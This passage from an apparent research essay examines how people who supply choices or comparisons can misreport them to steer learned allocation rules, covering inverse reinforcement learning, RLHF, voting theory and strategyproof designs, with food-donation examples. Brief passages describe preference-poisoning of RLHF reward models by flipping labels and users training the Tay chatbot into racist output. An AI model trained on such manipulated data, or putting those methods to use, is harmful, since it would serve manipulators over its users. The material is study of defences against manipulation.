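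In a large crowd, each person therefore has much less to gain by steering the rule, as the theory predicts, but she may also lose her reason to behave better than usual. If so, an allocator trained on a million people would learn from choices that are less strategic and more selfish than those of a person who knows the outcome depends on her alone.

### Shading for gain and teaching an ideal

People can have two quite different reasons for changing their choices when they know that an allocator is learning from them:

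- **Shading for gain.** The pantry director picks smaller organisations to bring her own pantry more food.
- **Teaching an ideal.** A volunteer usually prefers short drives, but she picks the distant, poorer pantry because she thinks a machine should be less swayed by convenience than she is.

An allocator that treats the volunteer's answers as a record of how she normally chooses will overestimate how far she is willing to drive, even though she is not trying to get more for herself.

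The Frankfurt data show how much such changes can affect a learned rule. In both studies, Klockmann and colleagues fitted a utility function to each group's choices, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. When the dictator has more than the receiver, the function puts a weight of β on the receiver's money and 1 − β on the dictator's. Giving up one euro is then worthwhile for the dictator only if the receiver gains more than (1 − β)/β euros.

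| Dictators whose choices supplied the data | Estimated β | Gain to the receiver needed to justify giving up €1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trainer for her own pair | 0.39 | €1.50 |
| One of 100 trainers | 0.25 | €3.00 |
| Has a share in the later dictator's earnings | 0.34 | €1.90 |
| May get a share of the later receiver's earnings instead | 0.51 | €1.00 |

The participants came from the same student pool and played the same games. An allocator trained on the last group would transfer money whenever the receiver gained about as much as the dictator lost, while one trained on the pooled group would do so only if the receiver's gain were three times as large. The estimates are uncertain, particularly for the effect of pooling (p = 0.05), but the conditions under which people answered clearly affected what an algorithm would learn about their generosity.

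Which of these rules is right depends on what the designer wants to know. Teaching the machine an ideal distorts the data if the designer wants to predict which splits people will make or accept when no machine is learning. But if the designer wants to learn how people think a machine should divide money, their ordinary choices may be misleading. The same problem arose without any training incentive in *WeBuildAI*, where the staff member's comparisons disagreed with their written rule.

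Well-meant answers can also shift a rule further than selfish ones, because a shared ideal moves everyone's answers in the same direction. In the budget example, exaggerations in opposite directions could cancel out. But if all five people want a machine to be 0.1 more generous than they are and answer accordingly, the mean moves by the full 0.1.

This depends on people sharing the ideal. Most people agree that an even split is fair in the ultimatum game, but they disagree about what is fair in many real allocations. Treiman and colleagues give the example of donated kidneys, where people disagree over whether waiting time, age or urgency should come first. When ideals conflict, people have the same reason to exaggerate as when interests conflict.

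### Intuition or calculation

In the earlier ultimatum experiments, rejecting a low offer could serve both fairness and self-interest, because an AI that learned to make better offers would be fairer and also pay the responder more. Treiman was already running follow-up experiments on people's motives and strategies when the 2024 paper came out, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The results appeared the next year.

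*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated the two motives by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants trained an AI responder that would answer proposals in a later session, either from the participants themselves or from other people. An AI that learned to accept low offers would let a proposer keep most of the money. Participants who would face the AI themselves could therefore earn more by accepting low offers, both immediately and in the later session.

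Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely on intuition and social norms when they train AI, rather than working out what would pay them most. The result is good evidence against widespread selfish calculation in this setting, but weaker evidence for intuition, because someone who had carefully decided that AI should not tolerate unfair offers would make the same choice.

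Decision times in Frankfurt are weak evidence that dictators deliberated. Those who might receive part of the later receiver's earnings took an average of 13.9 seconds per choice, while those who would certainly share in the later dictator's earnings took 9.9. The longer times do not look like a quick, automatic reaction, but they do not show that anyone was calculating, because people also slow down when a choice is uncomfortable and Klockmann and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

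### Where people do steer for themselves

People seem readier to act strategically when the system learns only about them. Like allocators, recommendation systems give a user reason to choose with the future in mind, because they pick songs or videos based on what she has played and liked before. They are not allocators in the sense used here, since giving her a song leaves no less for anyone else. Her choices have a large influence on what she is offered, she sees the results quickly, and no stranger loses by what she does.

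*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) used a custom-built music player to test whether people adapt their behaviour to a recommendation algorithm. The researchers varied what they told participants about how the algorithm worked and the incentives that tied participants' behaviour to later outcomes. They concluded that such adaptation is common.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said that they also did this in everyday life. Some said they ignored content they liked to keep the system from recommending too much of it. This is a clear example of shading, because the person gives up something she wants now and misrepresents her taste to get better recommendations later. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how deliberate their habits are. But they show that many people understand the basic idea of making choices to influence an algorithm,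 so not having thought of it probably doesn't explain why participants in the money games did not steer selfishly.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies put anyone in the pantry director's position, where a false answer has no immediate downside but can bring benefits for years. In the dictator games, the selfish option paid more immediately, so a selfish dictator had no need to disguise anything. In the ultimatum experiments, either the choice that would bring higher offers later was also the fair one, or accepting low offers paid both immediately and later. The clearest evidence of selfish steering would be a choice that brings neither money nor fairness at the time and makes sense only as a way to change the allocation rule.

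In a direct test, researchers could ask participants to choose between pairs of strangers, and tell some participants that the rule learned from their choices will later divide real money among a group that includes them. The researchers could assign participants different characteristics, such as large or small households, and check whether their answers come to favour people like them. Varying the amount of money would test the formula's stake term, and separately varying the number of people who train the rule would test its influence term.

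The amounts would have to be larger than those in the ultimatum experiments, where acting fairly cost participants cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and suggest that personal gain may at some point outweigh the wish to teach fairness. The stakes in Frankfurt were higher, but still only a few euros for students who would never deal with each other again. A charity whose food supply depends on the rule has much more to lose by answering honestly, and its director can also tell herself that she is misreporting for her clients' sake.

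## How shaded choices pass through the learning algorithm

A learning algorithm receives people's choices but not their reasons, so it treats a choice shaded for gain the same as an identical choice made to teach it an ideal. How much the choice changes the allocation rule depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms learn by observing people do the task, and others learn from comparisons like the ones in *WeBuildAI*. One person can steer either kind, sometimes with little effort.

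### Learners that copy behaviour

Suppose an allocator learns from the deliveries that dispatchers arrange themselves. A common method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually act in line with their values but sometimes slip, and looks for the single set of values that makes all the observed behaviour most likely. Fickinger and colleagues show that, at the best fit, the system's expected behaviour has the same feature totals as the average demonstration. A feature total measures how much of something a demonstration contains, such as the number of deliveries to poor neighbourhoods.

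Say one dispatcher sends 6 deliveries a week to poor neighbourhoods and another sends 2. The system settles on 4. If the first dispatcher wants the system to send 6, she should send 10 herself while it is learning, because the average of 10 and 2 is 6. With N people, the demonstration that gets her what she wants is

N × (her own target) − (the sum of what the others show)

Subtracting the total that the other people send cancels their effect on the average. The more people there are, the more she has to exaggerate. If she wants an average of 6 and four colleagues send 2 each, she would need to send 5 × 6 − 8 = 22. If only 15 donations come in that week, she can raise the average to 4.6 at most, compared with 2.8 if she honestly sends 6.

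Real tasks have many features and many such limits, so the best false demonstration is harder to find by hand. Under some voting rules, the computation needed to find a useful lie offers some protection against lying. Fickinger and colleagues show that learners of this kind have no such protection. Their algorithm finds the physically possible demonstration whose feature totals come closest to the formula. This is a least-squares problem that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

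The algorithm requires knowledge of what the others will demonstrate. It also targets feature totals instead of the machine's final behaviour, which is harder to optimise directly. The companion paper by Fickinger and colleagues therefore calls its solution an approximate best response.

In that paper's grid simulation, the solver balanced what the second person earned on her own route against how well the machine would later serve her. Misleading the machine was better for her when the first person valued only a feature she didn't care about. Honesty was best when the two shared a taste, probably because the machine would already do much of what she wanted, so she would have lost more from a detour than she gained. These two cases show that both outcomes occur, but they don't establish how often.

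### Learners that use comparisons

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two labelers, the people who supply the comparisons. The first cares only about the first feature, with true weights of (1, 0), and the second cares only about the second feature, with true weights of (0, 1). Option *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and option *b* has (3/4, 0). The learner estimates each labeler's weights, adds them up and picks the option that scores higher under the total. It also allows for errors in its estimates, but the example assumes enough data to make the estimates exact.

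| | Weights | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler, honest | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler, honest | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum if both are honest | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First labeler's false report | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sum with the false report | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both labelers answer honestly, the learner picks *a*. If the first labeler answers as though she disliked the second feature, the learner picks *b*. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second labeler's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

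The trick is the same as with demonstrations. Her −1 cancels the second labeler's 1, so the learner ends up with her true weights and will also apply them to every later decision.

She doesn't have to pretend to dislike anything. If she reports (3, 0), which triples her real preference, the sum is (3, 1), and *b* beats *a* by 2.25 to 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means giving the answers she would usually give, but more consistently. If she answered honestly, she would pick *b* over *a* about 56% of the time. With weights of (3, 0), she would pick it 68% of the time, and no single answer would look odd.

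The second labeler can retaliate. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, their best replies to each other are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These sum to zero on both features, so the learner gets no information about what either labeler wants and has to break a tie.

Protecting the worst-off person does not solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, a method that picks the option whose lowest individual utility is highest. They keep the same two options but give the second labeler weights of (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, the method again picks *a*, which gives each labeler 1/2. If the first labeler reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from *a*, so the method switches to *b*, which gives her 3/4 and the second labeler 3/8. Total utility rises from 1 to 1 1/8, but the lowest utility, which the method is supposed to maximize, falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

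### Exaggerating about something nobody values

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one strategic labeler destroys almost all the social welfare. The case depends on a feature that nobody, including the labeler, cares about. The following numbers fit their construction.

Ten people care only about the first feature and the strategic labeler cares only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Option *a* has features (0.99, 0, 0) and option *b* has (0, 0.1, 0.995). If everyone is honest, the learner picks *a*, which is worth 9.9 in total to the ten and nothing to her. She would prefer *b*, which is worth 0.1 to her and nothing to anyone else.

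Now she claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 10. On the reported weights, *b* scores 9.95 and *a* scores 9.9, so the learner picks *b*, and true welfare falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

In the food example, the third feature might be the colour of a charity's van. The strategic labeler praises blue vans because the charity she wants to help happens to have one. The other labelers don't care about vans and answer honestly, so their answers don't offset hers. Exaggerating her real preference would not have worked, because *b* contains so little of what she values. Even a weight of 10 on the second feature would add only 1 point to *b*.

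The example also works only if her reported preference is as strong as those of the other ten combined. If the learner rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, *b* would score about 1 against 9.9 for *a*, and the lie would fail. She also gains only 0.1 from all this damage, so even a small downside to lying would outweigh the gain.

### What makes a learner easy to steer

These examples depend on three properties: people can report preferences of any intensity, the learner estimates each person's utility separately and adds up the estimates, and it then picks the single option with the highest total, however narrow the margin.

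The first two reinforce each other. Suppose ten people compare charities A and B many times. The pantry director's utility for A is 0.7 higher than for B, so she picks A 67% of the time when she answers honestly. The other nine each prefer B by 0.3 and pick A 43% of the time. A learner that adds up the estimated gaps gets 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 and picks B. If the director instead picks A 99% of the time, her estimated gap rises to 4.6, the sum becomes 1.9, and the learner picks A.

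If the learner pools everyone's answers and fits one model to them, the director has much less power. Her exaggeration raises the share of answers for A from 45% to 48%, and B stays ahead. Even if she picked A every time, A's share would stay below half.

The estimated gap has no upper limit because certainty corresponds to an infinite gap. If one set of weights fits all of a person's answers perfectly, doubling the weights makes those answers even more likely under the model, so the best fit has no finite size unless the designer imposes a limit. The problem is even plainer when people report numbers directly and the learner averages them. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that a single strategic person can move an unrestricted average anywhere she likes, whatever the others report.

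Pooling limits the director's power but does not remove her reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a pooled Bradley–Terry learner whose training questions resemble the decisions it will later make. They prove that scaling up her true weights always helps a person a little, so no report is ever extreme enough to be her best one. (How much this matters for RLHF in practice is disputed.)

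Ranking options, as *WeBuildAI* did, also limits how strongly a person can express a preference, but people can still misreport the order. With 100 possible recipients, a person who moves her favourite's closest rival from second place to last takes 98 points off the rival's Borda score. An and Du cite work showing that ordinary reward learning can behave like a hidden Borda count when it pools people whose preferences depend on factors the model does not record, and that this can give labelers a reason to misreport.

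The third property, sharp optimisation, turns a small change in the learned weights into a complete change of outcome. In the two-labeler example, a false report of (1, −0.49) changes nothing, while (1, −0.51) switches the choice from *a* to *b*. If the allocator instead picked at random, with odds set by the Bradley–Terry formula, the report of (1, −1) would lower the chance of *a* from 56% to 44%, and the first labeler would gain about 0.03 instead of 0.25. But the allocator would often pick the worse option even when everyone was honest, and average welfare would be 0.89 instead of 1.

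In RLHF, labelers' comparisons train a reward model to score possible replies, and a separate process then trains the language model to produce replies that score well. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that flipping labels shifts the reward model's training in a way that an attacker can calculate. The language model's final behaviour also depends on the optimiser and on the penalty for departing from the original model, so neither an attacker nor a labeler who wants a particular outcome can be sure of controlling it.

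### Strategic, careless and hostile answers

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. In all three cases their answers differ from their real preferences, but the effects on the learner differ and call for different defences.

Careless answers make a person's preferences look weaker. If the director answers half her questions at random, she picks A about 58% of the time instead of 67%, and her estimated gap falls from 0.7 to about 0.34. She loses influence, whereas exaggerating would have gained her some. Random errors also have no consistent direction, so more data can average them out, while more data from someone who is shading only narrows the learner's estimate around the false preference.

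Strategic answers can also be consistent with each other. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as answering every question from a false set of weights, with the usual amount of noise. They exclude going back and flipping some answers, because that would blur the line between manipulation and correcting one's own mistakes. Under their definition, a labeler who reports (1, −1) produces the same kind of data as someone who really has those weights, so a check for inconsistent answers would not catch her.

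Unlike a strategic user, a saboteur wants the system to fail, or to do something its designers would reject, and may not care how the result affects them personally. Researchers who study sabotage usually assume that a limited fraction of the data is corrupt and the rest is honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with the strategic case, in which every user wants to pull the system towards their own target. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of answers might stop a few saboteurs, but it would do little about a population in which everyone exaggerates by a similar amount. It might also discard honest answers from people with unusual views.

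Incentives that remove the personal gain from lying will lead a strategic person to answer honestly, but they won't deter someone who only wants to cause damage.

In practice, sabotage can be hard to separate from users pursuing their own preferences. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours a group of users had trained it to make racist comments. Microsoft saw this as sabotage. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters also wanted offensive entertainment, and that they pursued it with messages that were both extreme and very numerous. A limit on how far one message can move the system would address only how extreme the messages were, not how many there were.

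### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These examples prove that shading can do serious harm, but their numbers were chosen to make that harm possible, so they are no guide to how often a real allocator would face such a case.

The loss from misreporting is much smaller in a rough calculation that keeps the two labelers' true weights but makes the features of both options independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If both labelers are honest, their total utility averages 1.23. If the first reports (1, −1), the learner always picks the option she likes better, and the total averages 1.17. Her lie changes the decision in a quarter of cases and reduces welfare by about 5%, compared with 25% in the original example and nearly 100% in the worst case. The second labeler loses more than the total does, because his average falls from 0.62 to 0.50 while hers rises from 0.62 to 0.67.

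El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar point about the geometric median, a way of combining reports that limits each person's influence on the result. They prove that a person's relative gain from misreporting can be arbitrarily large, but only if her target lies in a very precise position compared with everyone else's reports. They therefore think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice.

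The random options are no more realistic than the chosen ones. In a real food programme, the same charities appear week after week, with the same combinations of features such as size and remoteness. A person who learns which features distinguish the charity she wants to help can use that knowledge in every comparison. Estimating the harm for a particular allocator would require its actual options and people's honest preferences, but shading hides those preferences.

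## Rules that leave little reason to shade, and what they cost

A designer can try to build a learner that makes honest answers everyone's best choice, but voting theory shows that there are limits on how well any such learner can perform.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that involves no chance is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her first choice. This holds when at least three options can win and voters can rank the options in any order. The theorem is the voting version of the 1973 theorem that applies to the assistance game, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Allowing chance helps only a little. Gibbard extended the result to lotteries in 1978, and in the form Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships and duples, which are rules that always choose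 between the same two options.

From this they derive a limit for learned rules. With k labelers, no payments and no restriction on preferences, a strategyproof RLHF method reaches at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. For 23 labelers, the number of people who taught the food project's rule, the limit is about 4%.

The proof turns an election into a learning problem. Each candidate becomes an option with a feature of its own, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking. Her first choice is worth 1 to her, her second choice just under 1, and everything else almost nothing. If the learning method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule it produces on these problems, which means that it must be a dictatorship or a duple. Both can do badly. Take ten labelers:

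- **Dictatorship.** The dictator ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method picks A, for a total welfare of 1, when B would have given almost 10.
- **Duple.** All ten labelers give their top two places to options that the method never considers. Whatever it picks, the total is almost 0.

In the proof for lotteries, each labeler has a different favourite, but all ten share the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator picks her own favourite, which is worth almost nothing to the others. The shared second choice could be any of a very large number of options, so the duples hardly ever select it. The expected total is again about 1, when almost 10 was available.

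This last step does not cover every strategyproof rule. A rule that draws a labeler at random and then tosses a coin between her top two options is strategyproof but is not a mixture of dictatorships and duples, and it would pick the shared second choice half the time. The limit still holds for such rules if each labeler ranks many private favourites above the shared choice, because the rule would have to spread its probability over all of them.

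The limit describes the worst case, which assumes that labelers can hold any preferences. Much better rules exist when the designer can exclude some preferences.

### The median of people's peaks

People's preferences in the budget example were single-peaked, meaning each person had one best value and liked other values less the farther they were from it. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof for all such preferences. Someone whose peak is below the median, for example, can raise the median by misreporting but cannot lower it.

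A group also cannot move the median in its favor by coordinating its members' reports. Everyone who would gain from a lower share already reports a figure below the median, so they cannot lower it by agreeing on different reports.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far away the losing side is. Suppose three people want to give a service 20% of a budget and two want to give it 90%, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen share and the share she wants.

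| Rule | Share | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, honest answers | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mean, when shading costs nothing | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Median, honest answers | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Here the manipulated mean serves the group much better than the honest median does. (If losses grew in proportion to distance instead, the median would be the best possible share.)

Moulin showed that the median stays strategyproof if the designer adds fixed votes of her own. With extra votes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the median of all nine votes is 0.40, the same share that shading produced under the mean. In the earlier budget example, where the five peaks ran from 0.5 to 0.9, the same four votes give 0.60, which also matches the share that shading produced. In both cases, people no longer have a reason to hide their real peaks.

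### From one number to many weights

Most allocators have to learn several weights, and taking the median of each separately can fail. For instance, we can add a third labeler to the two-labeler example, where option *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and option *b* has features (3/4, 0).

| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 1 | 0 |
| Second labeler | 0 | 1 |
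| Third labeler | 3 | 1 |
| Median if all are honest | 1 | 1 |
| Median if the first labeler reports (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |

With honest reports, *a* scores 1.00 and *b* scores 0.75. If the first labeler exaggerates, *a* scores 2.00 and *b* scores 2.25, so she gets *b*, which she prefers. She cannot lower the median weight on the second feature, but she can outweigh it by raising the median on the first, because *a* and *b* differ on both features.

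Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the allocator can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations fill a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The best policy then sets each feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative. Only the signs of the weights matter, so a median of weights works like a majority vote on each feature, and tripling a weight has no effect.

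In practice the learner has only noisy estimates of people's weights. The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), deals with the noise in four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region that probably contains the weights the labeler answered from. More comparisons make the region smaller.
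3. Pick one point from each labeler's region and take the median of each weight. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it would have under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler's gain from misreporting is then at most

C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

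where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeler answers and C is a constant. The rule is therefore approximately strategyproof, and halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

The factor κ measures how well a labeler's questions cover the features that a policy could change. If hardly any question varied the poverty rate, for example, the estimated weight on poverty would be close to arbitrary and κ would be large. Labelers cannot change κ, because it depends on the questions and not on the answers. The questions have to cover every policy, since a false report might steer the learner towards any of them, whereas guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require good coverage of only the best policy. If the designer only wants honesty to be nearly the best choice when everyone else is honest, the questions need to cover only the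 policy that honest answers lead to.

The guarantee is only approximate because noise can make a labeler who slightly likes a feature look as if she dislikes it. She may therefore exaggerate to make the sign of her weight clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their welfare guarantee still holds when labelers exaggerate in this way.

That guarantee bounds the shortfall from the best policy with two terms. The first shrinks like √(d/k) as more labelers join. The second scales like k√(d/n), so as labelers join, it shrinks only if the number of comparisons per labeler rises faster than the square of the number of labelers. With 19 labelers and seven features, the size of the food dataset, k√(d/n) falls to 1 only when each person answers about 2,500 comparisons, and the real participants answered 45.

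The proof of the first part also relies on the median of labelers' weights approaching their average as the number of labelers grows. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 0.9, the average is 0.3 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. The allocator would then minimise a feature that the group, on balance, wants more of.

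The rectangle assumption is harder still to accept for an allocator of scarce goods. In Pittsburgh, where donors tend to be in wealthier areas, the allocator cannot send food to the poorest neighbourhoods and also keep every drive short. Nearly all the participants agreed on both signs, so under a majority vote on signs the allocator would have had to do both. It needed to learn how many extra minutes of driving a poorer neighbourhood is worth, but the assumption rules out that trade-off.

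### Menus and votes on each decision

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules are strategyproof once people have reported their weights, leaving aside how preferences are estimated. Adapting a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, they show that every strategyproof rule works like a set of menus. Other people's reports determine the menu a person faces, and the rule gives her her favorite item on it.

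In the earlier budget example, one person wants a share of 0.5 and the four others want 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Under the median, her report can move the result anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, and an honest report produces 0.7, the closest she can get to 0.5. Under the mean, her report can move the result anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. An honest report again produces 0.7, but a lower one could produce 0.6, so she has a reason to shade.

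The menu result lets us check whether a rule is strategyproof, but it doesn't show how to construct one. Nobody has found an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for people who care about expected utility, so Wojtowicz and colleagues study families of rules that are easier to describe.

One family of rules settles each decision by a separate vote. To choose between charities A and B, the allocator uses each person's reported weights to work out which one she prefers, and counts that as her vote. The designer can make the probability of choosing A depend in any way on who votes for A, as long as an extra vote for A never lowers it and a unanimous vote decides the outcome. Majority voting and weighted voting both meet these conditions.

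The pantry director gains nothing by exaggerating under such a rule. Whether her estimated preference for A is 0.7 or 4.6, she has one vote for A, and reporting a preference for B could only make A less likely. Her total utility is the sum of what she gets from each decision, and she can vote honestly in all of them, so she does best by reporting her honest weights.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because each decision has only two options. The limit to two options is also a practical weakness, since a dispatcher with a truckload of bread may have 100 possible recipients. The designer could fix in advance which two charities each vote will compare, but then the other 98 cannot get the bread. If she runs a knockout tournament instead, a vote in one round affects who appears in the next, so a voter can again gain by voting falsely.

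Random dictatorship belongs to the same family. For each decision, the allocator draws one person at random, using probabilities the designer fixed before anyone reported, and does what that person would prefer. If 70% of equally weighted people prefer A, A has a 70% chance of being chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that answers at random with suitable odds can replace the draw and give every person the same expected welfare as the draw would, exactly or as closely as the designer wants.

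### What it costs to ignore intensity

Ignoring how strongly people prefer an option removes the reward for exaggeration, but it also ignores real differences in how much they care. Suppose one of ten people would gain 10 more if the food went to A instead of B, and the other nine would each gain 1 more if it went to B. Sending it to A is better by 1 in total, so it beats a coin toss by 0.5. Random dictatorship chooses A only 10% of the time and does worse than a coin toss by 0.4. A majority vote chooses B and does worse by 0.5.

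Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss has no limit. Whatever chances the designer fixes for the draw, preferences can make random dictatorship achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare. This is consistent with the 1/k result, which is an upper bound on what strategyproof rules can guarantee. If everyone's utilities ran from 0 to 1, an equal draw would always reach at least 1/k of the best total, because the person drawn gets 1 and the best total is at most k. When some people's utilities can be far larger than others', this guarantee no longer holds.

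The size of the loss depends on people's actual preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated it for four sets of human choices, giving each person the same chance of being drawn. The kidney data come from people who each made about 400 choices between two patients. The language-model data, from the Community Alignment collection, cover 2,387 people who compared chatbot replies. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a decision, so a margin of 0.52 corresponds to a split of 76 to 24.

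| Data | Majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model replies | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss grows as people agree less. It is largest in the Moral Machine data, where people's preferences differ in direction. In the kidney and food data, they differ mostly in strength.

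Much of this loss comes from the lottery. If everyone cared equally about every decision and the margin were always 0.52, random dictatorship would lose 48% of the welfare only because it lets the minority win 24% of the time. Majority voting on each decision would lose nothing in that case and is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not report how majority voting performs on the four datasets, so the table shows the welfare lost under random dictatorship, not the smallest loss possible under a strategyproof rule.

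The random-dictatorship lottery reduces welfare but spreads the benefits more evenly. When people's choices closely follow their preferences, welfare differs less between people under this lottery than under RLHF or the rule that maximises total welfare. Some people in the language-model data still end up worse off under the lottery than under a coin toss.

The table also leaves out the benefit of honest answers, because the calculation treats the recorded choices as honest under every rule. The earlier two-labeler example with random options allows a rough comparison:

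| Rule and behaviour | Average total utility |
|---|---|
| Sum of weights, both honest | 1.23 |
| Sum of weights, one labeler lies | 1.17 |
| Random dictatorship, both honest | 1.17 |
| Sum of weights, both lie | 1.00 |

Replacing the sum with random dictatorship would cause as much loss as one person's lie, but split the loss equally between the two labelers. The change is clearly worthwhile only if both would otherwise lie. A designer who expects most people to answer honestly, as participants in the money games often did even when honesty cost them money, might reasonably keep the sum.

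### A limit on what a group can gain

Voting on each decision requires the allocator to know who gave which answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that needs only the pooled comparisons. If 40% of people prefer some other option to A, at most 60% can have A as their favourite. The rule finds the lowest such upper limit for each option, then picks an option at random with probabilities proportional to these limits.

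Population-proportional alignment aims to give each option a chance of being chosen close to the share of people who like it best. It cannot match those shares exactly, because different populations can produce the same pooled comparisons.

The protection against misreporting is weaker than strategyproofness. If a fraction w of the population shares a favourite, no false report by that group can raise the favourite's chance above (1 + w)/2. A group of 20% therefore could not raise its favourite's chance above 60%. This limit is loose, and individuals may still gain by shading their reports within it, but a rule that always picks the top-scoring option has no such limit.

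Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When a group misreported, the chance of its favourite film rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under a version of their rule that leans slightly towards popular films. Quality was again lower, with people preferring the basic rule's choice to a randomly picked film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's.

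### The dispute over pooled RLHF

Designers would not need any of these rules if ordinary RLHF were already strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof in a limiting case. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2023 that RLHF behaves like a hidden Borda count, which people can manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues give examples of RLHF methods that reward lying. These results rest on different assumptions.

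| | Wojtowicz and colleagues | Siththaranjan and co-authors | Kleine Buening and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether manipulation pays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment of answers | Pooled | Pooled | Fitted separately for each labeler |
| What the system does | Answers at random, with the model's odds | Picks the top-scoring option | Picks the top-scoring option |

The examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues concern methods that estimate each labeler's utility separately and then take the sum or the minimum, so they do not bear directly on the dispute. The disagreement is between the first two columns, and a small election shows where it comes from. Seven people compare every pair of three options and always choose the one they prefer. Three rank the options A, B, C; two rank B, A, C; one ranks C, A, B; and one ranks C, B, A.

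| Comparisons won | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| One supporter of B puts A last | 8 | 8 | 5 |

These totals are Borda scores. Kim and colleagues also prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks the options in the same order. If the system always picks the top-scoring option, it picks A when everyone is honest. The lie creates a tie, so B's chance rises from zero to a half, and the liar gains.

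Now suppose the system faces the same three pairs in use and answers each at random, using the fitted model's odds. Fitting makes each option's expected number of wins match its share of wins in the training data. The lie therefore moves some wins from A to C and leaves B with as many as before. The liar prefers A to C, so the lie makes her worse off.

Random answers therefore remove the incentive to exaggerate in this example, but the proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues needs two more conditions. The first is that labels contain no noise, meaning people always choose the option they prefer. With noisy labels, people still gain a little by exaggerating, but someone who already picks her favourite 99% of the time has almost no room to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between the system's behaviour and the strategyproof limit shrinks exponentially as people's choices become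 more decisive.

The other condition is that the training questions have the same mix as the decisions the system will face. Otherwise a labeler can falsify her answers to questions that rarely come up in use, with little harm to herself, and so shift the weights that govern the decisions that do come up.

Real RLHF systems lie somewhere between answering at random and always picking the top option, depending on the penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model is equally likely to give either of two replies, a penalty weight of 1 reproduces the Bradley–Terry odds exactly. At a weight of 0.1, a reply preferred with 67% probability under the reward model is chosen over the other 99.9% of the time.

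An allocator built like the food project's would meet none of the three conditions, because the project's participants answered inconsistently, its questions concerned randomly generated charities, and its system shows dispatchers the highest-scoring recipients. Designers could bring the allocator closer to the limit by drawing questions from real decisions and choosing between recipients by lottery. But if every participant has the same weight in every question, the limit that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe is random dictatorship, which lost 31% of the welfare in the food data.

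## Making a false report costly

A designer who wants to account for how strongly people feel can instead make false answers more costly, which raises c in the shading formula. The cost can come from the choices themselves, payments, a limited stock of credits or audits.

### Choices with real consequences

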